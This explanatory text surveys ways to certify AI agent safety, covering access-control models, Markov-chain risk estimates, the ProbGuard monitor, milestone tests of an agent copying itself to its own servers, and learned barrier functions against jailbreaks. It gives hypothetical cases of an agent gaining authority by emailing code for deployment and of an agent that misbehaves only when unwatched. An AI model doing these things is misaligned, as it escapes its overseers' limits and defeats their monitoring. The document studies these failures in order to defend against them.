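- If commands can't delete or destroy anything, the question is still undecidable, according to a lecture on the model, Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*.
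- If each command performs only one operation, the question is decidable. But no command can then create a file and record its owner, so Harrison and colleagues considered such systems unrealistic.

In *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later corrected two errors in the original arguments, including one in the analysis of single-operation commands, but the original conclusions still hold.

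To be sure of an answer, a designer must therefore choose commands simple enough to analyse. Even then, the certificate does not cover what the trusted subjects do. If Joe persuades Sam to let a friend read Data, the right has spread, but the test was run on the assumption that Sam would not do this.

### The take-grant model

Another group found a useful system in which the question is easy. Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, and Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, developed fast tests for what became the take-grant model. It represents permissions as a graph, in which an arrow from A to B lists the rights that A has over B. Only subjects can act, but objects can also hold rights, as a folder might hold keys. The graph can change in only four ways:

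- Take: a subject with the right "take" over B can copy any right that B has.
- Grant: a subject with the right "grant" over B can give B any right that it has itself.
- Create: a subject can create a new subject or object and have any rights over it.
- Remove: a subject can delete any of its own rights.

Suppose an office agent has only the right "grant" over a bookkeeper, who can read the payroll file. Nobody has the right "take". It seems that the agent can give rights to the bookkeeper but never receive any. However, a fourth node lets the agent get access, as in an example from Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*:

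1. The agent creates a folder and has the rights "take" and "grant" over it.
2. The agent gives the bookkeeper the right "grant" over the folder.
3. The bookkeeper gives the folder the right to read the payroll file.
4. The agent takes that right from the folder.

Rights can pass in either direction between two subjects joined by a "take" or "grant" arrow, because the subjects can always build a route opposite to the arrow. So if a chain of such arrows connects a group of subjects, any right that one of them has can reach all the others. Snyder calls the largest such groups islands.

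Rights can also pass between islands through a chain of objects, called a bridge. In a bridge, either all the arrows are "take" arrows pointing the same way, or "take" arrows point inwards from both ends with one "grant" arrow between them. Two further conditions cover rights that start or end at an object. A computer can check all these conditions in time proportional to the size of the graph, even though subjects may create any number of new nodes.

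If the bookkeeper were an object, such as a locked box that the agent can only put things into, nobody could carry out step 3, and the agent could never read the payroll file.

The test assumes that all subjects cooperate, which is realistic for programs under one attacker's control but pessimistic for honest bookkeepers. Snyder therefore also asks when a subject can steal a right, that is, get it without any original holder granting it to anyone. In the office, theft is impossible because the agent would need the right "take" over the bookkeeper, and nobody has that right. If the agent had it from the start, it could copy the right to read the payroll file in one step. Snyder's definition still allows an attacker to trick the holders into helping in other ways, such as granting a different right.

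Sandhu (1991) showed that the take-grant and Bell-LaPadula models are both efficiently decidable cases of one more general model, so useful systems can be simple enough to certify. The take-grant certificate holds only if nobody can change permissions except by the four rules. It also doesn't cover how information moves, which Bishop and Snyder (1979), in *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*, treat as a separate problem. For example, the bookkeeper can read the payroll file and tell the agent everyone's salary without giving the agent any right to the file.

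### Permission and authority

*Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) distinguishes permission (what a subject may do directly) from authority (what it can bring about, including through others). In an example from Karp (2026), a service updates a database on request, so someone with permission only to call the service also has the authority to update the database.

A subject can gain authority without any change to the access matrix. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler that kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there. Users could also name a file for debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The user never had permission to write to that file, so no right leaked in Harrison and colleagues' sense.

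The compiler is a confused deputy, because it acts for the user but with permissions the user doesn't have. It can't easily check the file name for itself, because users may have good reasons to write to other directories and the compiler's programmers can't know which files will be sensitive on each computer (Aarhus University lecture slides, 2023).

UT Austin's lecture *The Confused Deputy* describes a better solution. The program that starts the compiler opens the debugging file, using only the user's permissions, and passes the open file to the compiler. A user who can't write to the billing file then can't use this option to make the compiler write to it. Security researchers call such an open file a capability, because it both identifies the file and carries the permission to use it.

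Certifying authority requires an upper bound on what a subject could eventually bring about. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) formalises Miller's informal definitions and distinguishes several kinds of bound. A topological bound uses only the graph of permissions and assumes that every program may do anything its permissions allow. It is safe but often far too high. A behavioural bound also uses facts about what particular programs will do, so it can be lower, but someone has to prove those facts.

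Suppose an agent's only permission is to email a colleague who can deploy code to the company's website. Its permission list never grows, and a certificate for the list is correct. But the agent can email the colleague a program and ask them to deploy it as an urgent fix. If the colleague agrees, the agent's code runs on the website, where it may be able to read customers' records or charge their cards. Effect exclusivity doesn't prevent this, because the agent's only action was sending a permitted email.

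The topological bound on the agent's authority therefore includes everything the colleague can do and everything the deployed code could do. A lower behavioural bound would need a proof that the colleague never deploys harmful code, however convincing the email, and nobody can prove that about a person.

The company could instead direct the agent's requests to a program that can only restore the website's previous version. It could then prove from the program's code that the most the agent can do is trigger that restoration. But this limit holds only if the agent can no longer email the colleague, or anyone else with wider permissions who might act on its request.

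## Simplified world models with estimated transition probabilities

A company can count how often its employees have deployed unreviewed code, even though nobody can prove that they will never deploy an agent's harmful code. A designer can use such counts to estimate the transition probabilities in a small model of the agent and its surroundings, and then calculate the risk of failure in that model exactly. Whether the result applies to the real agent depends on how the designer chose the model's states and where the counts came from.

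### From a long run to a few states

The usual model is a Markov chain, which is a list of states and the probabilities of moving from one to another. These probabilities depend only on the present state. To build a chain from an agent's logs, a designer chooses a few true-or-false facts, notes which of them hold at each moment, and counts how often one combination follows another. Computer scientists call replacing detailed states with lists of true-or-false facts "predicate abstraction".

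*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household agent that must never be out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Each state records three facts taken from the rule: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for ten minutes. If the stove is on and the agent left two minutes ago, the state is (1, 0, 0). The failure state is (1, 0, 1). Three facts allow at most eight states, and the designer can drop the impossible ones, such as being in the kitchen and away from it at once. In the recorded data, 31 of the 184 steps from "stove off, agent in the kitchen" led to the stove being on, so the chain's estimated probability for that transition is 31/184, or about 17%.

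A transition that never occurs in the logs would get a probability of zero, as if it were impossible. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues avoid this by adding one imaginary observation to every transition that could physically happen. If an agent has left a state ten times without failing, and three next states are possible, including failure, the estimated chance of failure is 1/13 instead of 0. They add nothing to impossible transitions, such as a crashed car going on to reach its destination.

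Researchers choose the states in several ways. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues write the facts by hand, which took about 200 lines of code for the household agent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) automatically groups similar steps into states such as "plan" and "retry". *ATLAS* (2026) uses a language model to simplify the actions and observations in an agent's logs, then learns a chain from the simplified logs. It applies this method to agents that test computer systems for security flaws.

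### The risk of failure as a barrier function

Suppose an agent answers customers' complaints. The only fact its designer records is whether the customer is angry, so a conversation is either calm or strained. A run finishes when the agent settles the complaint and fails if it promises something the company can't deliver. The designer has logs of 140 runs, all of which began calm:

| Present state | Next: calm | Next: strained | Next: finished | Next: failed | Total steps |
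|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 800 (0.8) | 100 (0.1) | 100 (0.1) | 0 | 1,000 |
| Strained | 60 (0.6) | 0 | 30 (0.3) | 10 (0.1) | 100 |

Let c be the probability that a calm conversation ever leads to failure, and s the same probability for a strained one. Each must equal the average of its values at the next step:

- c = 0.8c + 0.1s
- s = 0.6c + 0.1

The first equation gives c = s/2. Putting this into the second gives s = 0.3s + 0.1, so s = 1/7, or 14.3%, and c = 1/14, or 7.1%.

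These probabilities, with 1 for the failed state and 0 for the finished state, form a barrier function because the two equations keep the expected next value equal to the present one. They are the smallest valid barrier function for this chain, since every probabilistic barrier function is an upper bound on the risk. Setting B to 0.1 at calm and 0.2 at strained also meets all the conditions, but shows only that the risk from calm is at most 10%.

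A designer who has a finite chain therefore doesn't need to search for a barrier function. Solving one linear equation per state gives the best one, without the slack that made some of the polynomial certificates poor, and all the uncertainty in the result comes from the chain itself.

The 7.1% risk from calm is also the share of recorded runs that failed, 10 out of 140. The two figures are always equal when the designer uses plain counts from complete runs with the same starting state, because the average number of visits to each state is then the same in the chain and in the logs. Before a run starts, the chain therefore gives the same estimate as counting failures. It becomes useful during a run, when the harness can detect that the conversation has become strained and the risk has doubled.

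It also shows that the risk comes from the strained state, which an average run visits 0.71 times, with a 10% chance of failure on each visit. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* uses a breakdown like this to estimate, without repeating the full benchmark, how a local change such as giving the agent a fallback tool would affect the success rate.

### One state that covers two situations

Now suppose that a supervisor was watching half of the strained conversations in the logs, and that the agent makes impossible promises only when nobody is watching. The strained state then covers two situations:

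| Strained conversation | Next: calm | Next: finished | Next: failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Unwatched | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average in the logs | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

If the company deploys the agent without supervisors, the second equation becomes s = 0.6c + 0.2. The risk is then 28.6% from the strained state and 14.3% from the calm state, twice the certified figure.

More data of the same kind wouldn't correct this. With a million runs, half of them watched, the designer would have a very precise estimate of 0.1 for a probability that is 0.2 in deployment.

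Testing whether the chain fits the logs may not reveal the problem either. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* compares each chain with a model in which the next state also depends on the previous state, and rejects the chain if that model fits enough better to justify its extra parameters. In simulations, all 30 collections of runs from a chain with one step of memory passed the full set of checks, and all 15 from a process with two steps failed. But the complaints chain would also pass. Watched and unwatched conversations become calm again equally often, so the earlier states don't indicate whether anyone is watching.

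The evidence for the checks is also limited to simulated runs. In the main test, seven artificial agents each produced 400 runs, half for fitting the chain and half for testing it. The predicted chance of success within a given number of steps was never off by more than 5.3 percentage points. However, the simulated agents were Markov chains, and *Measuring the Unmeasurable* states that the result does not prove that real agents are.

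Merging histories under average probabilities can make a proof false, whereas under worst-case reasoning it can only make the proof impossible. The designer could restore the guarantee by assuming the highest known failure probability, 0.2, for every strained conversation. This would certify a risk of at most 14.3% starting from a calm conversation, with or without a supervisor. But the designer would have to know that 0.2 is the worst case, which the average in the logs doesn't show.

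### What ProbGuard guarantees

ProbGuard, built by Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, uses an estimated chain to warn of failures before they happen. It learns the chain from recorded runs before deployment. During a run, it identifies the current state, looks up the probability of staying safe from there, and intervenes if that probability is below a threshold. One minus this probability is the barrier function from the complaints example. With a threshold of 90%, ProbGuard would let a calm conversation continue but intervene when it became strained, because the probability of staying safe would fall from 92.9% to 85.7%.

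ProbGuard includes a theorem on how many runs it needs for the risk computed from the learned chain to be within ε of the risk in the true chain, with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof bounds the error in each transition probability, then bounds the effect of these errors on the overall risk.

For the first step, *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement* (2016) uses a simple, standard statistical inequality. After n visits to a state, the estimate of a given transition probability is off by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, 185 visits are enough. An error of 0.1 is still large when the probability itself is small. If the strained conversations fail with an estimated probability of 0.1, the true value could be anything from 0 to 0.2, and the risk when starting from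 calm could be anything from 0 to 14.3%. This error is as large as the one from the missing supervisor, but it shrinks as the designer collects more runs.

The second step matters because small errors can build up over a long run. Suppose that at each step a car stays in the same state with probability 0.9998, crashes with probability 0.0001 and arrives with probability 0.0001. Its risk of crashing before it arrives is 50%. If the designer estimates the probability of a crash as 0.0002 and the probability of staying in the same state as 0.9997, the computed risk is 67%.

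ProbGuard's theorem accounts for this with an amplification factor, and the required number of visits grows with the square of that factor. For the household agent, the measured factors ranged from 1 to 481. For driving, they were between 10 million and 100 million, because the car stayed in the same abstract state more than 99.9% of the time.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, certifying the household chains would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs. The full guarantee is infeasible for driving, so Wang, Poskitt and colleagues use plain counts there and seek a guarantee about only one safety property at a time, which would take 185 to 1,016 runs. They deliberately recorded only 30 runs for each driving scenario and each household task, to test whether the warnings are useful without certifying the chains.

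Even with enough runs, the proof relies on a larger assumption, that an unknown Markov chain governs the agent's behaviour and has the same abstract states as the learned chain. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't cover errors from a poor choice of states. In the complaints example, the designer could meet every requirement on the number of runs and certify a risk close to 7.1%, and the deployed agent could still fail twice as often.

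### How well ProbGuard works as a warning system

The driving tests ran Baidu's Apollo driving system in a simulator. Apollo combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model, so the tests show that the method works for other kinds of controller but aren't evidence about language-model agents.

Some traffic rules include a deadline. For example, when the light is green and the way is clear, the car must start moving within ten seconds. The colour of the light and the speed of the car don't determine how much time is left, so they aren't a sufficient state on their own. ProbGuard adds a countdown to the state and records a failure if the countdown ends before the car moves.

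ProbGuard warned of the violation in all seven scenarios. With a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on a separate set of safe runs, and its average warning times ranged from 0.01 seconds, which is too short to be useful, to 15.84 seconds. With a threshold of 0.7, the longest warning time was 38.66 seconds, but ProbGuard also raised an alarm on every safe run, so that figure does not show that it can predict violations.

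The household tests are closer to the agents discussed here. The agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, and carried out simulated tasks with and without ProbGuard. When ProbGuard detected too much risk, it either halted the agent or re-prompted it by adding a warning to the model's context. The warning named the rule at risk, the current state and the transition that made a violation likely.

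| Response to a warning | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | none | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Re-prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Halting at the strictest threshold reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the agent completed only about one task in ten. Re-prompting reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and preserved four fifths of the completed tasks, a much better trade-off for most uses.

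With a threshold of 0.9 and re-prompting, 14% of runs were unsafe, so the threshold doesn't limit unsafe runs to 10%. Re-prompting gives the model a warning, which it can ignore. ProbGuard also learned its chain from runs without warnings, and by Ray's argument about refusals, such runs can't show what the agent does after a warning.

Halting avoids this difficulty, since the agent does nothing afterwards. But halting an agent that has left a real stove on doesn't turn the stove off. For these cases, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues suggest other responses, such as sending the agent back to the kitchen or asking a person for help. A certificate would have to include the chance that these responses fail.

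### Progress through a dangerous task

A developer may also want to know the risk that an agent completes a dangerous task, such as setting up its own servers and copying itself to them. Successes may be too rare to count, so testers divide the task into milestones. They prepare the situation at the start of each milestone and let the agent try that step several times. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what it proves if all these attempts fail, a result the paper calls a clean sheet.

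The state in their model is the number of milestones the agent has passed, and the failure set contains only the state in which it has passed them all. The deployed agent has a budget of B attempts, each a try at a single milestone. The risk depends heavily on how much progress an unsuccessful attempt erases. Under full reset, the agent goes back to the beginning, and under full retention, it keeps every milestone it has passed. In a task with checkpoints, it goes back only to the latest one.

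Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to a published test from 2024, in which Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. They first find an upper bound on the success rates. If an agent succeeds with probability p at every milestone, it fails all 40 attempts with probability (1 − p)^40. This is at least 2.5% only if p is at most 8.8%, so the 40 failures rule out a higher p at 97.5% confidence. The success rates could differ between milestones, but their product, the probability of four successes in a row, is largest when they are equal.

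Under full reset, the agent needs four successes in a row. In B attempts, such a streak can end at any attempt from the fourth to the last, so there are B − 3 possible streaks, each with probability at most 0.088^4, or about 0.00006. The risk is therefore at most (B − 3) × 0.00006, which stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. This bound slightly overstates the risk because it counts overlapping streaks separately. A computer-assisted proof that avoids this double counting extends the limit to 185 attempts.

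Under full retention, the agent needs four successes anywhere among its attempts. With p = 8.8%, the probability of at least four successes is 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven, so the same test record with no successes supports a claim of at most 1% risk for no more than ten attempts.

| What an unsuccessful attempt erases | Attempts covered, simple bound | Attempts covered, exact calculation |
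|---|---|---|
| All progress | 169 | 185 |
| Progress since a checkpoint after the second milestone | 20 | not calculated |
| Nothing | 9 | 10 |

The middle row comes from applying the simple bound to a task with one checkpoint. A single checkpoint reduces the number of attempts from 169 to 20. Doubling a large budget roughly doubles a small risk under full reset, but can multiply it by almost 16 under full retention, because the agent has twice as many chances at each of the four milestones.

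More testing also helps much less under full retention. Increasing the unsuccessful attempts at each milestone from 10 to 20 raises the simple bound for full reset from 169 attempts to 2,427, but raises the exact limit for full retention only from 10 to 19.

Testers can save effort by choosing which milestones to test. Suppose a task has three milestones that the agent must pass in a row and a fourth that it can retry without losing progress. With a large enough budget, the agent will almost certainly pass the fourth, even if most attempts fail. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that, as the accepted risk becomes very small, the most efficient tests in such cases divide nearly all test attempts equally among the other three.

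### The transport assumption

The numbers in the table describe attempts in a simple model, and a real agent may learn from its mistakes, take notes or get advice from a user. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that the bounds still apply to such an agent under three conditions:

- The agent's progress changes only as the model allows, so it can't skip a milestone, find another route or keep progress that an unsuccessful attempt should erase.
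- Every attempt uses up one unit of the budget.
- After every possible history, the probability that the next attempt succeeds is no higher than the success probability measured in testing for that milestone.

The proof uses a barrier function W(i, R), the probability that the simple model completes the task after passing i milestones, with R attempts left. Passing a milestone never makes completion less likely, so W is at least as high after a successful attempt as after a failed one. If an agent succeeds less often than the model, its expected W after the next attempt is therefore no higher than its current W, whatever the agent remembers and however it adapts. The starting value of W is thus an upper bound on the risk for any agent that meets the conditions.

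The third condition requires more than a low average success rate. Suppose the agent always succeeds with the 5% of users who give it very good instructions and never succeeds with the rest. In tests with randomly chosen users, it would succeed 5% of the time at each milestone. For a task with two milestones, full retention and two attempts, the risk under the model is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. The true risk is 5%, because an agent that passes the first milestone is certain to pass the second. As with the missing supervisor in the complaints example, the error arises because one state covers situations with very different risks.

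Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use the term "transport assumption" for the claim that success rates measured in the prepared situations are upper limits on the success rates in deployment, whatever happened before. The tests don't check this. An agent that reaches a milestone by itself may be in a better position than one that starts from a milestone the testers prepared, because it may know the passwords it chose earlier or understand the code it has written. The agent may also improve between attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that estimates based on milestones can understate how often agents complete whole tasks.

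The reset rule also assumes that an agent has to start again after it fails. An agent that keeps its notes, files and accounts may keep most of its progress. The claim of 169 attempts would then be wrong, and the correct number could be closer to ten. More failures in the prepared situations would lower the estimated success rates there, but they wouldn't show what the agent keeps when it fails elsewhere.

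## Barrier functions learned from text and from a model's activations

A designer who chooses a few states by hand may leave out the fact that matters, like the missing supervisor in the complaints example. Several research groups instead define the state as either the text the agent has read and written or the language model's activations on that text. They then train a neural network to give each state a safety score. The network may pick up details that a designer would not think to list, but researchers still have to show that its scores behave like a barrier function.

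### A safety value function over text

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland et al., 2025) builds a guardrail of this kind, called ReGuard, for agents that act in the world. In its theory, an encoder turns the recent history of observations and actions into a latent state z, a list of numbers inside the language model, and a decoder turns z back into a state of the world. The failure set consists of states of the world, such as a bank balance below the user's monthly living costs. A margin function ℓ measures the distance to failure and is negative inside the failure set.

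The latent safe set contains every z from which some policy (a rule for choosing actions) keeps the decoded state out of the failure set forever. It is the viability kernel, expressed in terms of what the agent knows. To find it, Pandya and colleagues define a safety value function:

V(z) = the maximum, over all policies, of the smallest margin that ever occurs from z onwards.

V(z) is therefore the smallest margin the agent reaches when it does its best to avoid failure. The latent safe set consists of the states with V(z) ≥ 0.

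Suppose a shopping cart contains items priced at $40, $30, $20, $10 and $5. The budget is $50, and the agent can remove two items before the order goes through. The margin is the budget minus the total at checkout.

| First removal | Best second removal | Total at checkout | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $30 | $35 | +$15 |
| $30 | $40 | $35 | +$15 |
| $20 | $40 | $45 | +$5 |
| $10 | $40 | $55 | −$5 |
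| $5 | $40 | $60 | −$10 |

The value of the starting cart is +$15. Removing the $5 item brings the total closer to the budget but makes failure certain, because the one remaining removal can't eliminate the rest of the excess.

The last column is Q(z, a), the value of taking action a first and acting as safely as possible afterwards. It follows a recursion:

- Q(z, a) = the smaller of the next state's margin and V(next z);
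- V(z) = the largest Q(z, a) over all actions a.

If chance affects the next state, Pandya and colleagues use the expected value of V(next z), which weakens the guarantee. An action that leads to a value of +5 with probability 90% and −5 with probability 10% has an expected value of +4, so it can count as safe even though one run in ten fails.

The filter computes Q for each action the main agent proposes. If Q is positive, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, it replaces it with the action that has the highest Q. These replacements make up the recovery policy, which gives the harness an action to take in states where refusing is unsafe.

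Nobody can compute V exactly over all possible texts. Pandya and colleagues therefore trained a Llama model with one billion parameters to estimate Q, by letting it act in a simulator that reported the margin after each step. They also changed the recursion so that standard training methods would converge:

Q(z, a) = (1 − γ) × margin + γ × (the smaller of the margin and V(next z)), with γ = 0.99.

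This change makes distant failures count for less. Suppose the margin is +1 at every step until an unavoidable failure, and −1 from then on. The computed value is −1 just before the failure, but it rises with the number of steps remaining and becomes positive at 70. This makes no difference to a shopping task with five steps. But an agent that works for hundreds of steps could be certain to fail and still have a positive value, even after perfect training.

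### Driving, shopping and giving advice

In the first test, the agent steers a simulated car past two obstacles. At each step it reads a text description of the car's position and surroundings, and chooses left, right or straight on. Pandya and colleagues also trained a guardrail that uses the car's true position instead of the text. Its performance shows roughly how well any guardrail could do.

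| What steers the car | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail that sees the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard, from text | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on another model's safety verdicts | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no extra training | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, no extra training | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard performed nearly as well as the guardrail that had full information. This was easier than it would be for most agents because the text gave the car's heading and its distance from each obstacle and the edges of the road.

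ReGuard was less reliable at judging proposed actions. It correctly classified 99% of the safe actions but only 56% of the unsafe ones, meaning those after which its recovery policy would fail. It missed the rest because it overestimated its ability to recover. The states that ReGuard scores as safe are therefore not an invariant set under its recovery policy. ReGuard could still be useful as a warning system, but its scores can't serve as a safety certificate.

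Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard as a filter on three Llama models of different sizes. They compared it with a classifier that predicted only whether the next action would cause an immediate failure. The classifier stopped the simulation whenever it detected danger, which gave it the lowest failure rate, but the cars reached the goal no more often than without it. They also paired the classifier with a recovery policy that had reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it steered throughout. The success rate still barely improved, because the classifier often warned too late for any steering to help. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models, which is good evidence for scoring actions by their effects many steps ahead.

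The shopping test used carts of up to ten items, a budget of $50 and at most five removals. ReGuard kept the total within budget for seven of the eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without extra training. The small Llama model on which ReGuard is based succeeded with five, and a difference of two carts is weak evidence that ReGuard's extra training helped.

In the third test, the agent could act only through a simulated driver, played by another Llama model. When the driver's planned action looked dangerous, ReGuard wrote it a sentence of advice. With ReGuard's advice, the failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4% for a driver with no special instructions, and from 67.8% to 57.1% for one that did the opposite of what ReGuard advised unless the advice sounded urgent.

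However, ReGuard's prompt included the correct steering direction, which the guardrail with access to the true state had computed. The test therefore measures how well ReGuard persuades the driver, not whether it can work out what to advise. The learned values are also specific to this simulated driver, and a human might react differently to the same sentence.

Pandya and colleagues say ReGuard has no formal guarantee, though they suggest statistical tests after training could provide one. Another limitation they identify is that it needs a simulator that reports outcomes reliably. A simulator for a car can be built from the laws of motion, but one for an agent that emails suppliers would have to predict how the suppliers reply, and errors in those predictions would carry over into the safety scores.

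### Steering a model's activations

If failure means producing a certain kind of text, a classifier can score the text directly, without a simulator of the world. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) applies a similar value function to text generation. An exact state would include the intermediate results that the model stores for every token (a word or part of a word) so far. This store grows with each token, so Karnik and Bansal keep only the twentieth-layer activations at the latest token. The next token also depends on the discarded results, so this summary passes the sufficiency test only if it preserves everything relevant in them.

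The failure set contains the texts that a classifier, trained on about 58 million tweets, rates as more likely than not to be offensive. A second network learns to predict from the language model's activations whether the text will enter this set. It detected unsafe continuations earlier and more accurately than two previous methods. But the tests treated the first classifier's labels as the correct answers, so they couldn't reveal harmful texts that it misses.

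Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, train networks that they explicitly call barrier functions. Their method, BarrierSteer, works as follows:

1. The language model answers harmful requests, many of them disguised by known attack methods. A classifier labels each answer as safe or unsafe.
2. The software records the activations at every token and gives them the label of the whole answer. This produces about 2.75 million examples for each language model.
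3. Four small networks learn to turn activations into numbers. Training penalises a safe example if any of the four numbers is negative, and an unsafe example unless at least one is clearly negative.
4. While the model generates text, the software watches these numbers. If one becomes negative, it changes the activations to move them back towards the safe region, staying as close as it can to the model's original course.

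The training in step 3 compares scores with labels and does not use transitions between states. The networks are therefore classifiers, and nothing in their training makes the region they score as safe an invariant set. The software also intervenes only after a score has become negative, whereas a proof of invariance must show that the system never leaves the set.

Tran and colleagues prove a theorem about a single correction. It assumes that the activations move exactly as the correction directs, and it doesn't cover what happens when the model produces its next token. If the combined score is negative, the theorem guarantees that one correction multiplies the size of the violation by at most e^(−α), where α is the steering strength. The main tests used α = 0.01, which guarantees a reduction of only about 1%. Tran and colleagues state that a corrected state may still be outside the safe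 region and that BarrierSteer gives no worst-case guarantee.

It nevertheless works well against known attacks. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded without and with BarrierSteer. The known attacks used the same nine methods as the training data but different harmful requests. The adaptive attacks were optimised against the defended model.

| Model | Known attacks: without | Known attacks: with | Adaptive attacks: without | Adaptive attacks: with |
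|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 0.0% | 70% | 53.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 0.8% | 74% | 19.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1% | 1.3% | 72% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 0.7% | 62% | 24.8% |

An invariant set would hold against both known and adaptive attacks. None of the known attacks against Gemma succeeded, but adaptive attacks still succeeded more than half of the time. In those cases, the attacker had either found harmful text that the barriers score as safe or overcome the correction.

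The side effects were mostly small at this strength, but Qwen's score on a school mathematics test fell from 24.9% to 13.0%. With α = 1, adaptive attacks on Qwen succeeded only 2.7% of the time, but the model refused 77% of harmless requests, up from 28% without steering.

Designers can also train barriers separately and combine them. In another test on Qwen, Tran and colleagues trained one barrier for each of 14 kinds of harm, such as fraud and violence. The share of harmful answers fell from 22.8% to an average of 4.7% with a single barrier, and to 0.9% with all 14 merged into one function. However, the merged function is still a classifier fitted to labelled examples.

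The same approach can treat a whole conversation as the system. *TRACE* (2026) describes a filter called NBF-LLM, whose state is a numerical summary of the dialogue so far. The filter uses a learned barrier to predict which turns will push the conversation into the unsafe region, and blocks them. The training conversations came from four kinds of attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so this barrier too depends on a sample of attacks.

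### A theorem about an idealised transformer

A proof about activations needs a rule for how they change. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* (Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada, 2025) obtains one by simplifying the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A real transformer processes text in a series of separate layers, whereas the simplified model treats depth in the network as time and lets the activations change continuously. The paper also adds a controller that can steer the first token's activations in any direction.

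The safe set contains the states in which a classifier's toxicity score for the last token is at most a chosen threshold. Steering the first token changes how the last token moves before it changes this score, much as pressing a car's accelerator changes its speed before its position. The barrier condition therefore has to limit the score's acceleration as well as its speed.

Silvestre and colleagues prove that, for almost every choice of the transformer's weights, some steering input always satisfies this condition. The proof assumes that the score varies smoothly and has a nonzero gradient at and beyond the edge of the safe set. A controller that uses such inputs keeps the score below the threshold if the run starts in the safe set and is not already moving too fast towards the edge. They leave the design of this controller to others.

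Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, design a filter that also keeps the score a fixed distance below the threshold. This margin can compensate for some errors in the score. Suppose the filter uses a smooth copy of a classifier, and the copy's score never differs from the original's by more than 0.04. If the threshold is 0.5 and the filter keeps the copy's score at least 0.1 below it, the original's score can't exceed 0.44. The same arithmetic could give a limit on actual harm, but only if someone could bound the difference between the classifier's score and actual harm for every text.

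The transition rule is also only an approximation. Singh and colleagues point out that their model leaves out separate layers, rounding and the random choice of each word, so their guarantees don't apply to a language model in actual use.

The theorem is flexible because it covers almost any smooth score, but for the same reason it doesn't show that a score classifies text correctly. One could reverse the score so that insults count as safe and apologies as toxic, much as McLean reversed Bell and LaPadula's second rule. If the reversed score met the same mathematical conditions, the theorem would apply equally well.

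### When a learned function is a certificate

Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) note in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that any function meeting the conditions for a certificate is valid, however it was obtained. A neural network can therefore supply a valid certificate.

We can illustrate such a check with the customer-complaints chain, where the true risk of failure is 7.1% from the calm state and 14.3% from the strained state. Suppose two networks have each learned a score for the chain's states, and both give 1 to the failed state and 0 to the finished state.

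| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Score at calm | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Expected next score from calm | 0.079 | 0.070 |
| Score at strained | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Expected next score from strained | 0.148 | 0.142 |

The first network's score never rises in expectation, so the risk from the calm state is provably at most 8%. The second network's scores are closer to the true risks, but its score is not a certificate because it rises from 0.14 in the strained state to an expected 0.142 at the next step. The 7% it gives for the calm state is slightly too low. A learned score can therefore have a small average error and still not be a certificate.

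Abate and colleagues also show how to get a certificate from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it. In reinforcement learning, a value function gives the expected total of future rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. They prove that subtracting this function from a constant produces a certificate if the rewards are suitable and some further conditions hold. One condition is that the policy satisfies its specification with probability 1. The specification can combine safety with progress, as in "reach the goal and never enter a hole".

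They tested this on a grid of 400 cells, where a third of moves slip sideways. For each of eight specifications, they took one policy that always satisfies it and one that sometimes doesn't. They calculated the value functions exactly and checked the conditions at every state the policy could reach. All eight good policies passed, the other eight failed, and a separate verification program confirmed the results.

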